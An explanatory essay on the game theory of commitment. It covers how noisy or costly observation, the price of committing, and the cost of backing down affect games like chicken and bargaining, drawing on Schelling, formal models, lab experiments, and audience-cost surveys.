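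Theorists disagree about which equilibrium to expect. Van Damme and Hurkens proposed a selection theory that picks the one close to full commitment. Adolph and Wolfstetter (1996), in *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, object that this rejects a strict equilibrium in favour of a weak one. The leader would lose by switching actions in the pure equilibrium, but in the mixed one it gets the same payoff from both actions, so it has no payoff incentive to expand exactly 99% of the time. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer add that almost every learning or evolutionary process Oechssler and Schlag modelled led to the outcome without commitment.

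Noise can damage a reputation for toughness too. In the chain-store game, a monopolist faces a possible entrant in one market after another. Fighting an entrant costs more than sharing the market, so it pays only if it scares off later entrants. Earlier theorists showed that it can if entrants think there is a small chance that the monopolist is predisposed to fight. Adolph and Wolfstetter instead assume a small chance that the monopolist can bind itself to a plan. The entrants get a slightly unreliable report of that plan. In the only equilibrium outcome, every entrant enters and the monopolist never fights.

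The reason lies in the last market where the plan calls for a fight. A monopolist that can't commit has copied the plan up to that point, so the entrant still thinks a real commitment unlikely, and enters. The committed monopolist then loses money on a fight that deters no later entrants, and would prefer a plan without it. No plan that includes a fight can therefore be part of an equilibrium. Adolph and Wolfstetter exclude plans that involve randomising, but acknowledge that allowing them might produce other equilibria.

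With more players, commitment is less fragile than Bagwell's result suggests, though it can still fail. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) shows that in almost all games with finitely many actions, at least one subgame perfect outcome approximately survives when commitments are observed with slight noise. *Commitment and Observability in an Economic Environment* identifies exceptions in which the payoff from committing depends on prices that other people set.

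### How noise affects chicken

Unlike the outcome the leader wants in Bagwell's example, the outcome in which A wins at chicken is an equilibrium when both players choose at the same time. If B expects A to go straight, B swerves regardless of any report, and A has no reason to swerve. Noise therefore doesn't eliminate that outcome.

But the opposite outcome is now also an equilibrium. Suppose B is certain that A will swerve. If B gets a report that A's wheel is gone, B dismisses it as an error and goes straight. A expects this and swerves. A visible commitment would rule this outcome out, leaving the equilibrium that A prefers, but a noisy one may leave the drivers' expectations unchanged.

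A persuasive B could try to exploit this by convincing A that B regards all reports of missing steering wheels as false alarms. B could even arrange a stream of false reports. As with a blocked signal, the tactic helps B only if A knows about it before committing.

It is also hard to do honestly, because B would have to be almost certain beforehand that A will swerve. A report that is right 99% of the time multiplies by 99 the odds that A's wheel is gone. B will then pass the 10% threshold for swerving unless B had put the chance below about 1 in 890 before hearing the report. Even if reports are right only 90% of the time, B must have put the chance below about 1 in 80 to keep going straight. If B had more doubt than that, the report will make B swerve, and an A who knows this can safely commit if reports are accurate enough.

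Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer make the same objection to the whole line of research. The leader loses its advantage only if the follower has no use for information about what the leader did, which requires the follower to have no doubt at all. In real conflicts, people are seldom sure of an opponent's rationality, preferences or beliefs. They cite Maggi's finding that commitment can regain its value, even without mixed strategies, if the leader has private information that affects its choice. The follower then knows how each type of leader would act but not which type it faces, so it has a reason to look at what the leader did.

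Brams's omniscient driver foresees what A will actually do, so A can win without showing B anything. Bagwell's follower is certain because of the equilibrium and would stay certain even if the leader did something else, so against a follower like this A may show B a great deal without changing anything.

### When looking is expensive

B may have to slow down, hire a spy or read a long contract to find out the truth. According to Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, Várdy showed in 2004 that if checking takes any time, money or effort at all, the leader loses its advantage in every pure-strategy equilibrium. A follower who is already certain what the leader has done won't bother to check. The leader knows this, so it does whatever it would have done in secret.

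In Várdy's game, a mixed equilibrium can still preserve the value of commitment if the cost of looking is small enough, but this isn't true of every game. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Várdy, 2013) shows that, in several standard models of competition between firms, a small cost of looking leaves the firms with the same equilibrium payoffs as if the follower couldn't see the leader's action.

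The result depends on players being perfectly rational. Morgan and Várdy also tried quantal-response equilibrium, in which players choose better actions more often than worse ones but sometimes make mistakes. This restored the value of commitment. If the leader might have made a mistake, the follower can't be certain what the leader has done, so it can learn something by looking. A more rational opponent might therefore be harder to influence with a commitment than an ordinary opponent, provided that the leader is equally rational and both know it.

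The value of commitment also depends on what the follower can pay to observe. In the contests that Morgan and Várdy study in *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*, the follower can pay to see how much effort the leader made, but not how effective it was, and commitment has no value, however small the cost of observing. In their tournaments, the follower can pay to see how effective the effort was, and commitment keeps its full value if the cost is small enough. This difference makes sense if a follower who is sure of the leader's effort still can't be sure how effective it was.

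In chicken, the value of looking depends on what B already believes. Let λ be the probability B assigns to A having thrown out the wheel, and suppose A would otherwise swerve. If B looks, it swerves when the wheel is gone and goes straight when it isn't, for an expected payoff of 1 - 2λ. Without looking, B expects 1 - 11λ from going straight or -λ from swerving. Looking is therefore worth 9λ if λ is below 10%, and 1 - λ if it is higher. If looking reduces B's payoff by 0.05, B should look unless λ is below about 0.6% or above 95%.

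Looking is never worth more than 0.9 to B. If A knows that the effort of looking would lower B's payoff by more than that, A can be sure that B won't look. A capable B might therefore discourage A from committing by openly making A's car that hard to inspect. As with false reports, this doesn't rule out the equilibrium in which B expects A to go straight and swerves without looking.

### What people do in experiments

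Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested Bagwell's prediction on 120 students in Berlin. Leaders could commit to an aggressive action or hold back, with payoffs much like those in Bagwell's example. A leader earned 4.80 German marks if they committed and the follower gave way, and 3.20 if they held back and the follower stood firm. The students kept the same role for five rounds and met a new opponent in each round.

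In the noisy versions, leaders sealed their decision in an envelope and drew a numbered chip that determined whether the follower got a true or false report of it. The reports were wrong 1% of the time in one group and 10% in another, while followers in a third group saw the leaders' choices directly. Another 22 students played ten rounds with reports that were wrong 10% of the time.

| Reports | Leaders who committed in the first round | Leaders who committed in the last round |
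|---|---|---|
| Always right | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Wrong 1% of the time | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Wrong 10% of the time, five rounds | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Wrong 10% of the time, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

Bagwell's pure equilibrium predicts that leaders will hold back in all the noisy versions. Inexperienced leaders often did so when the noise was high, but most of them learned to commit. Committing was profitable because followers believed the reports. When followers in the noisy versions read that the leader had committed, they stood firm only 16 times out of 212. Huck and Müller think that some leaders in the version without noise changed their choices out of boredom.

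The last-round figures fit the mixed equilibrium, in which leaders should commit 99% or 90% of the time. But too few followers got a report that the leader had held back, so the other half of the prediction, about how followers respond to such reports, could not be tested. A simpler explanation is that leaders committed because they noticed that followers ignored the noise.

Other experiments also suggest that commitments between ordinary people survive small obstacles to observation but not large ones. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer report that when Morgan and Várdy made followers pay to see the leader's action in a 2004 experiment, leaders kept their advantage if the price was low and lost it if the price was high. In two further experiments, where the follower saw the leader's action only some of the time, the advantage tended to grow with the chance of being seen. These experiments don't show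 how perfectly rational opponents would behave, and their players risked losing a few marks rather than crashing.

Poulsen (2007), in *Learning to Make Strategic Moves*, tested whether people will choose ignorance as a defence. In Copenhagen, 254 participants played 15 rounds of a bargaining game. In each round, player A demanded a share of 100 points, and then player B did the same. If the demands added up to 100 or less, each player got what they had asked for. Otherwise, both got nothing. If B sees A's demand, A can ask for most of the points and leave B to choose between the rest and nothing. Some Bs could decide beforehand not to see A's demand, and in one version A learned of that decision before making the demand. B's average earnings were as follows.

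| | B refuses to look | B looks |
|---|---|---|
| A knows which B has chosen | 46.3 | 31.2 |
| A doesn't know which B has chosen | 21.4 | 33.7 |

Refusing to look earned B about 15 points more when A knew about it and about 12 points less when A didn't. This closely matches the argument that a block must come early and the other side must know about it. When B openly refused to look, A demanded exactly half in 343 of 382 cases, and 93% of pairs reached a deal. When B openly chose to look, A demanded 63 points on average, and 76% of pairs reached a deal. As a result, A earned about the same either way.

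Most people did not immediately see the advantage of ignorance. When A knew whether B would look, more than 60% of Bs initially chose to look, but fewer than 15% did by the end. When A couldn't know, Bs usually looked throughout. Poulsen suggests that people arrive with a general belief that information is good and have to unlearn it. Poulsen and Roos (2010), in *Do people make strategic commitments?*, likewise conclude that people learn to avoid the information, but only after substantial time. A player who already understood this would have an advantage in the early rounds, and in a conflict that happens only once, the other player may have no later rounds in which to learn.

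In a related experiment that Poulsen describes, one player set the lowest offer they would accept, and the other could look at that limit before making an offer. Many refused to look and offered half, although looking was free and they could not announce their refusal beforehand. Many of those who did look wouldn't offer most of the money even when the other player would accept nothing less.

Bargainers who can't see each other's demands can still settle on an equal split, which is an equilibrium if both expect it. Chicken has no such compromise, because it is not an equilibrium for both drivers to swerve. A driver who openly refuses to look at the other's commitment can stop the other from winning just by committing, but still has to play the original game.

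## Whether a commitment can be made too costly to take on

A driver whom the opponent can see may still keep the steering wheel if getting rid of it costs too much. In the running example, a commitment that is sure to work gains A 1.1 over the mixed equilibrium, 1 over mutual swerving and 2 over certain defeat. A should not commit if the cost exceeds the gain over the outcome A otherwise expects, so B can prevent the commitment by raising its cost above that gain. This is hardest to do when A expects to lose, because the gain is then largest.

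A loses whatever it gives up to commit, even if B then yields. B must distinguish this loss from the penalty for backing down, which A suffers only if it swerves. If B raises that penalty, for example by telling the newspapers how foolish A would look for swerving, B strengthens A's commitment.

B should also spend at most 0.9 to prevent A's commitment, which lowers B's payoff from -0.1 in the mixed equilibrium to -1. A would pay up to 1.1 to commit, so B needs a method that adds more than about 1.2 to A's cost for every 1 that B spends. A failed attempt does B little harm, because if A commits anyway, B sees that the wheel is gone and swerves, losing only what it spent on top of the usual -1.

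### Audiences, insurers and agents

A negotiator who stakes their reputation on a result needs an audience. In Schelling's version of the union example, the leaders want $2, expect management to offer $1.60, and persuade the members that any negotiator who gets much less than $2 is incompetent. The tactic fails unless the members learn both the opening demand and the final result. Schelling notes that a side with no audience of its own may try to exclude the other side's. If both sides have audiences and fear deadlock, they may agree to keep the negotiations secret. A negotiator could still leak the demand, but would then face the consequences of breaking the agreement.

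B can stop A from insuring against a crash by buying the policy first, because no company will sell a second full policy. Being the insured driver rather than facing one is worth 2 to B, well above the 0.9 that B should pay just to keep the policy off the market. It is also worth 2 to A, so the policy will likely go to whoever buys faster or has better credit.

Negotiating through an agent is another easy way to commit. Schelling notes that a motorist settling a claim out of court can't threaten to sue as convincingly as an insurance company, which has a reputation to protect in later cases. A government's negotiators can also hold firm if the law fixes their position and the legislature won't meet in time to change it. B can respond by refusing to deal with anyone who lacks the authority to settle.

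If A plans to post a bond that it forfeits by swerving, the bond must be larger than 9 to commit A. B can prevent this without closing off every source, by making sure that nobody will guarantee more than 9.

Removing only some commitments can hurt a leader more than removing all of them, as Bizzotto and colleagues illustrate with two identical firms choosing how much to produce. Each earns about 0.12 if they choose simultaneously, and a leader free to commit to any output earns 0.4. Now suppose the leader must restrict itself either to outputs between 1/8 and 1/3 or to outputs outside that range. If it picks outputs outside the range, the follower may expect an output of only 1/8 and produce so much that 1/8 is the leader's best remaining choice. To avoid this, the leader may restrict itself to the range, produce 1/3 and earn about 0.08. This can only happen if the leader can't decline to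 commit. A driver in chicken can always decline by keeping the steering wheel, so B can't use this method there.

### Punishing the attempt

B might also get the authorities to fine anyone who removes a steering wheel. If A would otherwise play the mixed equilibrium, a fine above 1.1 deters A when the police catch every offender, and a fine above 2.2 does when they catch half. Detection should be fairly easy, because a commitment doesn't help A if nobody notices it.

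Punishment is less promising if B has to carry it out. Once the wheel is gone, punishing A leaves B worse off and can't bring the wheel back, so A may not believe the threat. B does better if the punisher has separate reasons to act, as a traffic court does, or if B wants to keep a reputation for punishing that future opponents will know about.

### Seeming to have committed first

A may also choose not to commit if B might already be committed. If B would swerve when uncommitted, A faces the same choice as a B who is unsure about A's wheel. A then does better to swerve than to commit if the chance that B is committed is above 0.1. Below 0.1, the risk still reduces how much A should be willing to give up to commit. The table shows the most A should give up, assuming that if A waits, it learns whether B is committed before choosing.

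| Chance that B is already committed | If both would otherwise swerve | If they would otherwise play the mixed equilibrium | If A would otherwise lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1.1 | 2 |
| 2% | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.78 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.45 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

A modest fee for committing and a modest suspicion that B is committed can therefore deter A from committing, even when neither would be enough alone. For example, with a fee of 0.6, a 5% chance that B is committed is enough to deter A if A would otherwise expect both to swerve.

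B can create the suspicion by bluffing. If A commits anyway and B sees it, B can still swerve and get -1. The bluff fails if A can inspect B's car before committing. If B instead makes the suspicion credible by secretly committing some of the time, B runs the same risk as in any race to commit, since A may commit too.

### Small costs in models of bargaining

Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008), in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*, studied bargaining in which both sides can buy a binding commitment at a low price. Two negotiators are dividing a sum of money, and each simultaneously either pays to commit to a demand or waits. If only one commits, that player gets their demand and the other gets the rest. If both commit and their demands exceed the total, both get nothing. If both wait, they divide the money according to a split they already know.

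Suppose two agents are dividing $10, each gets $5 if both wait, and committing costs $0.10. Committing to $5 or less is pointless, because waiting yields at least as much and saves the $0.10. So any opponent who commits will demand more than $5.

That makes moderate demands pointless too. For example, a demand for $7 earns $6.90 against an opponent who waits and loses $0.10 against one who commits. The player could instead demand the full $10 with probability 70% and wait otherwise. This averages $8.43 against an opponent who waits and loses at most $0.07 on average against one who commits. The same argument rules out every demand between $5 and $10, so each player will either demand everything or wait.

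This leaves three equilibria. In two, one player takes the whole $10 and the other waits. In the third, both choose at random, and the results depend on the price as follows.

| Price of committing | Chance that each player demands everything | Chance of conflict | Each player's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 98% | 96% | $0.10 |
| $1 | 80% | 64% | $1 |
| $2.50 | 50% | 25% | $2.50 |
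| $4 | 20% | 4% | $4 |
| $5 or more | 0% | 0% | $5 |

The price of committing has to reach $5 before it stops both players from committing, because a successful commitment adds $5 to the $5 a player gets by waiting. Below $5, a higher price still makes both players better off in the third equilibrium, because they clash less often.

Raising the price for A alone has a different effect. If A must pay $4 and B still pays $0.10, then by the same algebra B demands everything only 20% of the time, while A still does so 98% of the time. A's expected payoff rises to $4 and B's stays at $0.10. This happens because each player in a mixed equilibrium demands everything just often enough to keep the other indifferent, and real negotiators may not behave that way. If A's price is above $5, however, A always waits, and B can demand everything and keep $9.90. Ellingsen and Miettinen (2007) concluded in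 an earlier version, *Disagreement and Authority*, that a strongly unequal relationship of authority is the only alternative to costly conflict. An opponent who raises the other side's price above $5 creates that kind of inequality.

If commitment costs nothing, waiting never beats demanding everything, since both earn nothing against an opponent who demands everything, and waiting earns less against one who waits. Asheim and Perea (2017), in *Algorithms for cautious reasoning in games*, point out that Ellingsen and Miettinen stopped one step too early in this case. If players keep eliminating strategies that are never better and sometimes worse, they also eliminate waiting, and conflict is certain. Asheim and Perea recover the original three equilibria by assuming instead that players treat an opponent's worse choices as infinitely less likely than better ones. With a positive cost, waiting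 survives without this assumption, because a player who expects conflict can at least save the $0.10.

The results also change if commitments sometimes fail. Ellingsen and Miettinen show that when each attempt succeeds with probability q and costs little, both players try to commit and conflict occurs with probability q². That is 81% if q is 90%, but 1% if q is 10%. In the $10 example with a 90% success rate, trying to commit against an opponent who also tries is worth $0.45 more than waiting. A price above $0.45 would stop both from trying at once, although one might still try if the other waited. Tatur, in *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*, finds that as both players' power to commit approaches zero, every equilibrium approaches a generalised form of the Nash bargaining solution. An opponent who can't make commitments expensive enough may therefore do better by making them unreliable.

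Compromise becomes possible again if players announce their demands before deciding whether to try to commit to them. Li (2011), in *Commitment and compromise in bargaining*, finds that both compromise and incompatible commitments can then be equilibria. In Miettinen and Perea's *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, players take turns making offers and can commit before each round. If the cost of committing is small but rises with the share demanded, the player who moves second has the advantage, so a cost too low to prevent commitments can still affect which player does better.

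Low-cost commitments can also protect a fair division. In *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, Pei (2025) considers two players who bargain repeatedly. Their last agreement is the default whenever neither commits, so a player who gives way worsens their own default. Pei proves that if the players are patient enough and committing costs little enough, there are equilibria in which both commit to half in almost every period. They must occasionally do something else, because a player who was sure the other would commit to half could save the cost by not committing. Other equilibria exist, but the result suggests that an opponent who makes commitments expensive may also be removing a defence against exploitation.

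In Dutta and Ishii's (2013) *Coordinating by Not Committing*, players pay a small cost each time they give up some of their options, over as many rounds as they like. They can also give up the right to make further commitments. In games where the players agree on which equilibrium is best, such as pure coordination games, they end up reaching it, often without anyone committing. When commitments are free, two players may each commit to their part of a bad equilibrium, but with even a tiny cost, each would rather let the other commit and avoid the cost. This result does not apply to Chicken, because the drivers disagree about who should win.

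People may value commitment less than these models assume. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) had pairs of participants divide €12. If they failed to agree, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing. In theory, a responder who could commit in advance to a minimum should have demanded €10, but most demanded about half of the €12. If a responder can expect only about €6 from committing, a price well below €10 should be enough to deter them. However, when both players could commit, proposers did so even though in theory they had nothing to gain. Committing was free in this experiment, so it doesn't show how people respond to a price.

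### When a high price makes the commitment stronger

Making a large sacrifice to commit can help A by showing that A is serious. If drivers give up little by throwing out a steering wheel, those with a spare under the seat may do it too, and B can't tell which drivers are unable to turn.

Suppose there are two types of driver. Bluffers value a win at 1 and have a spare wheel, so they can still swerve if B keeps coming. Determined drivers value a win at 5 and have no spare. Both types get -1 from losing and -10 from crashing, and both expect to lose if they keep the wheel. A commitment that makes B yield is therefore worth 2 to a bluffer and 6 to a determined driver.

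When B sees a wheel fly out, B gets -1 by swerving and an expected 1 - 11d by going straight, where d is the probability that the driver is determined. B should therefore swerve if d is above 2/11, or about 18%. The effect of the price depends on how common determined drivers are.

| Price of committing | Who commits if 10% are determined | B's average payoff | Who commits if 30% are determined | B's average payoff |
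|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Nobody | 1 | Everybody | -1 |
| 3 | Determined drivers | 0.8 | Determined drivers | 0.4 |
| 7 | Nobody | 1 | Nobody | 1 |

If 10% of drivers are determined and the price is 0.5, B can safely ignore a missing steering wheel, because too many bluffers would copy the determined drivers. Determined drivers therefore keep the wheel, since they would probably crash if they threw it out. Raising the price to 3 backfires because no bluffer would pay 3 for something worth 2. B then has to believe anyone who pays, and determined drivers start to win.

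If 30% of drivers are determined, the same increase helps B. At 0.5, there is an equilibrium in which every driver throws out the wheel and B yields to them all, whereas at 3, B has to yield only to the determined drivers.

Making commitment more burdensome for A backfires when B could have dismissed easy commitments as bluffs and the new burden deters bluffers but not determined drivers. To avoid this, B needs a good estimate of how much A values winning. Predicting well helps B make that estimate, but a determined A has a reason to hide how much is at stake until B has set the burden.

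Making it impossible for A to commit avoids the problem, because A then can't prove its resolve by accepting a penalty for committing. But few restrictions rule out commitment entirely. For example, a negotiator who breaks a secrecy agreement to make a public vow, and accepts the consequences, may convince the other side more than one who was free to speak publicly.

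## Whether backing down can be made cheap

If B fails to prevent a commitment, it can still try to weaken it. Suppose A has posted a bond of 12 that it forfeits by swerving. Because the penalty is above 9, A would rather crash than swerve, and B can expect only -1. If B can get the penalty cut to 6 and then goes straight, A gets -7 by swerving and -10 by crashing, so A would rather swerve.

Reducing the penalty for backing down can work when a forfeit, a contract or a reputation is all that keeps a player from doing so. It can't work against a driver in a game of chicken who has thrown away the steering wheel, because that driver can no longer turn, whatever refund or excuse is offered.

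### How far the penalty has to fall

Cutting the penalty to 6 puts the two drivers back in a game of chicken, but it doesn't make A yield. If B swerves, A still gets 1 by going straight and -6 by swerving, so B must still convince A that it will go straight.

Let q be the probability A assigns to B going straight, and p the penalty. A expects -p - q from swerving and 1 - 11q from going straight, so A swerves if q is above (1 + p)/10.

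| Penalty after the cut | How sure A must be that B will go straight |
|---|---|
| 12 | Even certainty isn't enough |
| 8.5 | 95% |
| 6 | 70% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 2 | 30% |
| 0 | 10% |

Cutting the penalty to just below 9 therefore helps B only if A already believes B. With a deeper cut, B needs to persuade A less. If the penalty is 6 and the drivers play the mixed equilibrium, they crash 7% of the time, but B's expected payoff is -0.1, which is 0.9 better than giving way to a committed A.

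B also needs to know that the cut has worked. If B goes straight because it wrongly believes that A will now swerve, both crash. As when B races to commit first, going straight is better for B than giving way only if the chance that A will swerve is above about 82%.

A can prepare for this attack by posting a larger bond. Halving a penalty of 12 brings it below the threshold, but halving a penalty of 30 leaves it at 15, which is still above. The extra 18 costs A little while the commitment holds, because A forfeits the bond only if it swerves. A's main difficulty is raising that much or finding someone to guarantee it.

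### Why a bribe is not enough

B might offer to compensate A for backing down. As long as A expects B to yield, it expects a payoff of 1. If A swerves while B goes straight, A gets -1 - p, where p is the penalty for swerving, so B would have to pay at least 2 + p, or 14 if the bond is 12. But B would gain only 2, because its payoff would rise from -1 to 1. Even with no penalty, B would have to hand over its entire gain.

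Schelling remarks that when two cars meet on a narrow road, the deadlock is worse because drivers have no custom of bidding for the right of way. Bidding wouldn't help here, because winning is worth the same to both drivers. If a win were worth 20 to B, B could pay A 14 to yield and still gain 6.

A smaller payment can work once A is sure that B will go straight. Swerving then gives A -1 - p and going straight gives -10, so any payment over p - 9 is enough to make A swerve. If the penalty is 10, B would pay just over 1 and end up with just under 0, which is better than the -1 from giving way. If the penalty is 12, B would have to pay more than 3 and would do better to give way. So even when A is sure that B will go straight, buying A off is worthwhile for B only if the penalty is below 11. If it is larger, B has to reduce the penalty itself, for less than it would cost to compensate A.

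### Pressing whoever holds the penalty

Schelling's house buyer, who values the house at $20,000, has bet a third party $5,000 that they won't pay more than $16,000. Schelling points out that the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, threatening to sell for $16,000 otherwise. The third party has little reason to refuse, because the buyer won't pay more than $16,000 while the bet stands, and so the third party will never collect.

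Suppose the buyer and seller would settle on $18,000 without the bet. The seller pays the third party $200 for the release, sells for $18,000 and nets $17,800 instead of $16,000. The buyer pays $2,000 more than the bet was meant to allow.

The third party might weaken the bet without being asked. If they cut the forfeit to $1,000 and the seller holds out for $18,000, the buyer still gains $1,000 by buying, and the third party collects $1,000 instead of nothing. Similarly, whoever would receive A's bond of 12 gets nothing if A crashes, but gets 6 if they reduce the bond to 6 and A swerves. A player who wants a commitment to last should not make the penalty payable to someone who only wants the money.

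Schelling explains the weakness by distinguishing a "transfer cost" from a "real cost". Losing the bet only moves money from the buyer to a third party, so if everyone involved can join the negotiation, the bet settles nothing. It binds the buyer only to the extent that reaching the third party is expensive.

The buyer can therefore strengthen the commitment by betting with many people. Suppose the buyer makes 50 bets of $100 each. The seller would have to get 31 of them cancelled before the buyer would pay $18,000, because the buyer would then forfeit only $1,900 to gain $2,000. If finding and paying each bettor costs more than about $65, the seller would spend more than the extra $2,000 from the sale. Schelling also imagines institutions that specialise in holding such contracts and whose business depends on never renegotiating them. They would turn down offers that would tempt an ordinary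 third party, because accepting would drive away future customers.

### Supplying an excuse

A damaged reputation is harder to repair, because no single person can waive the loss. But the committed party's opponent can change what onlookers think happened. Schelling calls this casuistry, and describes using it to convince the committed party that they were never committed, or that they misjudged what their commitment requires.

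Negotiators make it easier to back down when they tie their demands to principles. Schelling notes that it is hard to seem firmly committed to a wage of $2.0714, but easier to seem committed to a cost-of-living increase that comes to that figure. The other side can then argue about the principle. If a union has promised its members a rise in line with productivity, management can show that "productivity" has several meanings, so that the members can't tell whether their leaders have kept the promise. Management can also replace part of the wage with fringe benefits that nobody can convert into a wage figure. Such a way out weakens the commitment even before anyone uses it.

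In the running example, B might shout that A has a flat tyre. A can then pull over to check, and the spectators can't be sure that A has given way.

A will want the excuse only after concluding that B won't yield. Until then, the commitment is useful to A, so A will insist that the tyre is fine. Schelling says that once a threat has failed, both sides would like to undo it. But they may disagree about how, because different ways of undoing it lead to different outcomes.

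B is also watching, and if A backs down, B may decide that A's commitments are fraudulent and ignore the next one. Schelling therefore advises the side seeking a concession to find a rationalisation that denies itself too large a reward from it, since otherwise the other side won't concede. This is difficult for B if it is known for exploiting every sign of weakness. Even if B is skilled at finding excuses for A to back down, they may not persuade A if it expects a bigger demand to follow.

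### How an opponent raises or lowers the price of retreat

Other commanders also saw the value of giving an enemy a way out. *The Art of Commitment* cites not only Xenophon but also Sun Tzu's advice to leave a surrounded army an outlet, and the Roman general Scipio's maxim about building a golden bridge for a fleeing enemy.

Opponents don't always want to make it easy for the other side to back down. After 1958, the Chinese Communists kept up enough military pressure on Quemoy, a Nationalist-held island that the United States had become committed to defending, to make an American withdrawal look like a retreat under duress. Schelling suspects they enjoyed American discomfort and the quarrels it caused between Washington and the Nationalists.

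An opponent can also accidentally give the committed side more to lose by backing down. For about a decade, Western officials and commentators spoke of China and the Soviet Union as a single bloc. Schelling argued that this strengthened the Soviet commitment to defend China, because it led Soviet leaders to expect that the West would see inaction there as a failure to defend the Soviet Union itself. He recommended treating China and North Vietnam as separate from the Soviet Union well before any fighting, so that Soviet leaders would have less to lose by staying out.

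Ambiguity makes backing down less damaging, but not harmless. The Western powers had a clear commitment to West Berlin but only a vague one to the city as a whole. When the Berlin Wall went up, they interpreted their obligations as not requiring force, as the Soviets had probably expected. The American government then had to argue that it had lost no essential right, but it did not fully persuade people.

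The Soviet government faced a similar problem over Cuba. In September 1962, it warned that an attack on the island would start a war. The day after President Kennedy announced the blockade, it accused the United States of piracy and of dictating to Cuba, but did not directly address his demand that it remove the missiles. Schelling reads this as an attempt to dismantle an incomplete commitment by treating the crisis as a Caribbean affair, whereas Kennedy had presented it as a dispute with Moscow.

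A player can seldom get out of a firm commitment just by declaring it over. Schelling observes that a commitment that could be undone this way would have been useless from the start. Backing out also makes the player's other commitments harder to believe. After Rome failed to defend its Spanish ally Saguntum against Hannibal, a people called the Volciani told Roman envoys to look for allies where no one had heard of Saguntum.

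A player who expects to face persuasion can decide beforehand to ignore it. A Swiss order of April 1940 told every soldier that Switzerland would fight if attacked, and that they should treat any indication to the contrary, from any source, as enemy propaganda. A Norwegian directive of 1949 told officers to mobilise after an armed attack even without orders, and to assume that any order to stop was false. Schelling thinks the main purpose of both was discipline and morale, but they would also make it harder for an invader to talk a government into surrender. They would also prevent a government from calling off resistance for good reason.

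### Models in which players can back out at a price

In chicken, reducing the penalty for backing down has no effect until the penalty falls below 9. When players are dividing a sum of money and the penalty grows with the size of the concession, smaller reductions can also have an effect.

Dutta (2012), in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, traces the formal treatment of this idea to Crawford's 1982 model. Two bargainers announce demands at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each then decides whether to keep their demand or pay a cost to accept the other's offer. In Crawford's version, bargainers learn their own costs only after making their demands, and the cost is the same however much they concede. He used the model to study how commitments cause negotiations to fail.

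In Muthoo's (1996) *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic*, the cost of backing down instead grows with the size of the concession. Under certain assumptions, the game has a single equilibrium, in which a player's share rises with their marginal cost of revoking (the cost of conceding slightly more). Lowering A's marginal cost therefore reduces A's share, even if A never has to back down.

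Dutta combines known, growing costs with Crawford's two stages. Suppose A and B are dividing $100, and each loses $1 for every $1 they concede from their original demand. If A demands $80, B can reply by demanding $50, so the demands exceed the total by $30. If B gives way, B gets $20 but loses $30, which is worse than no deal. If A gives way, A gets $50 and loses $30, which is still better than no deal, so A gives way.

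A's large demand left B only $20, which made retreat too costly for B and so made B's commitment credible. Neither player can succeed with an extreme demand, and in equilibrium A gets between a third and two thirds of the money. Dutta's formula gives the following ranges if B's cost stays at $1 and A's changes.

| A's cost for each $1 conceded | A's lowest equilibrium share | A's highest equilibrium share |
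|---|---|---|
| $3 | $60 | $80 |
| $1 | $33 | $67 |
| $0.50 | $20 | $60 |
| $0.10 | $5 | $52 |

Reducing what A loses by backing down lowers both the least and the most A could get from a bargain. The old and new ranges overlap, so a particular bargain might not change, but A can no longer count on getting as much.

If both players' costs are extremely high, the range shrinks to a single division in which each player's share is proportional to its own cost. Two players with equal costs would each get half. If B then halved A's cost, A's share would fall to a third, even though backing down would still cost A far more than the whole $100. So B can benefit from a reduction that would be useless in chicken, provided the money is divisible and A's cost depends on how much it concedes.

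B can also make it easier for A to back down by asking for less. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2024) models the same principle, that players' demands determine how strongly each can commit. In that model, bargainers who are familiar with each other agree at once.

Players who don't know in advance how large the penalty for backing down will be may fail to reach a deal. In Dutta's *Bargaining with uncertain commitment*, they learn the penalties only after making their demands. Each may then find the penalty too large to justify backing down, and if both stick to their demands, neither gets anything. But under some assumptions about how the penalties are distributed, each player can demand half in equilibrium, and no equilibrium ends in disagreement. An opponent who plans to reduce the other side's penalty later, without knowing how well this will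 work, may still risk a breakdown.

### What leaders lose by backing down

For an elected leader, much of the penalty is the audience cost, the support lost by backing down from a public commitment. Audience costs are hard to measure from history because leaders who expect to lose a lot of support for breaking a threat tend not to make the threat. Researchers have therefore turned to survey experiments, in which people read about an imaginary crisis and judge how the president handled it.

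The political scientist Michael Tomz ran the best-known of these experiments in 2007 and found that making a threat and then backing down lowered the president's approval by 16 points. Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015), in *Backing Out or Backing In*, used a similar scenario with 2,226 Americans recruited online. One country had invaded another, and the president either threatened to send troops or promised to stay out, then either followed through or did the opposite. Some respondents also read that the president had changed course because of new information about American interests, and that military experts agreed.

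| What the president did | Approval |
|---|---|
| Promised to stay out and did | 51% |
| Threatened force, then backed down | 29% |
| Threatened force, then backed down because of new information | 65% |
| Threatened force and used it | 53% |
| Promised to stay out, then used force | 41% |
| Promised to stay out, then used force because of new information | 51% |

Backing down without an explanation lowered the president's approval by 22 points compared with never having made the threat, but backing down with new information raised it by 14 points compared with staying out from the start. In an earlier experiment by Levendusky and Horowitz, approval was also higher for backing down with new information than for staying out (39% against 33%), but the difference was not statistically significant.

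A leader who has already made a threat can either carry it out or back down. In the figures from Levy and colleagues, backing down without an explanation was 24 points less popular than using force, but backing down with an explanation was 12 points more popular than using force.

But respondents had no reason to doubt that the information existed or that the experts agreed. A real public may have only the leader's word, and rival politicians may dispute it. A follow-up tested the two parts of the explanation separately. Each helped on its own, and new intelligence helped slightly more than expert agreement. This suggests that the opponent could make backing down easier by publishing convincing evidence of how damaging the conflict would be.

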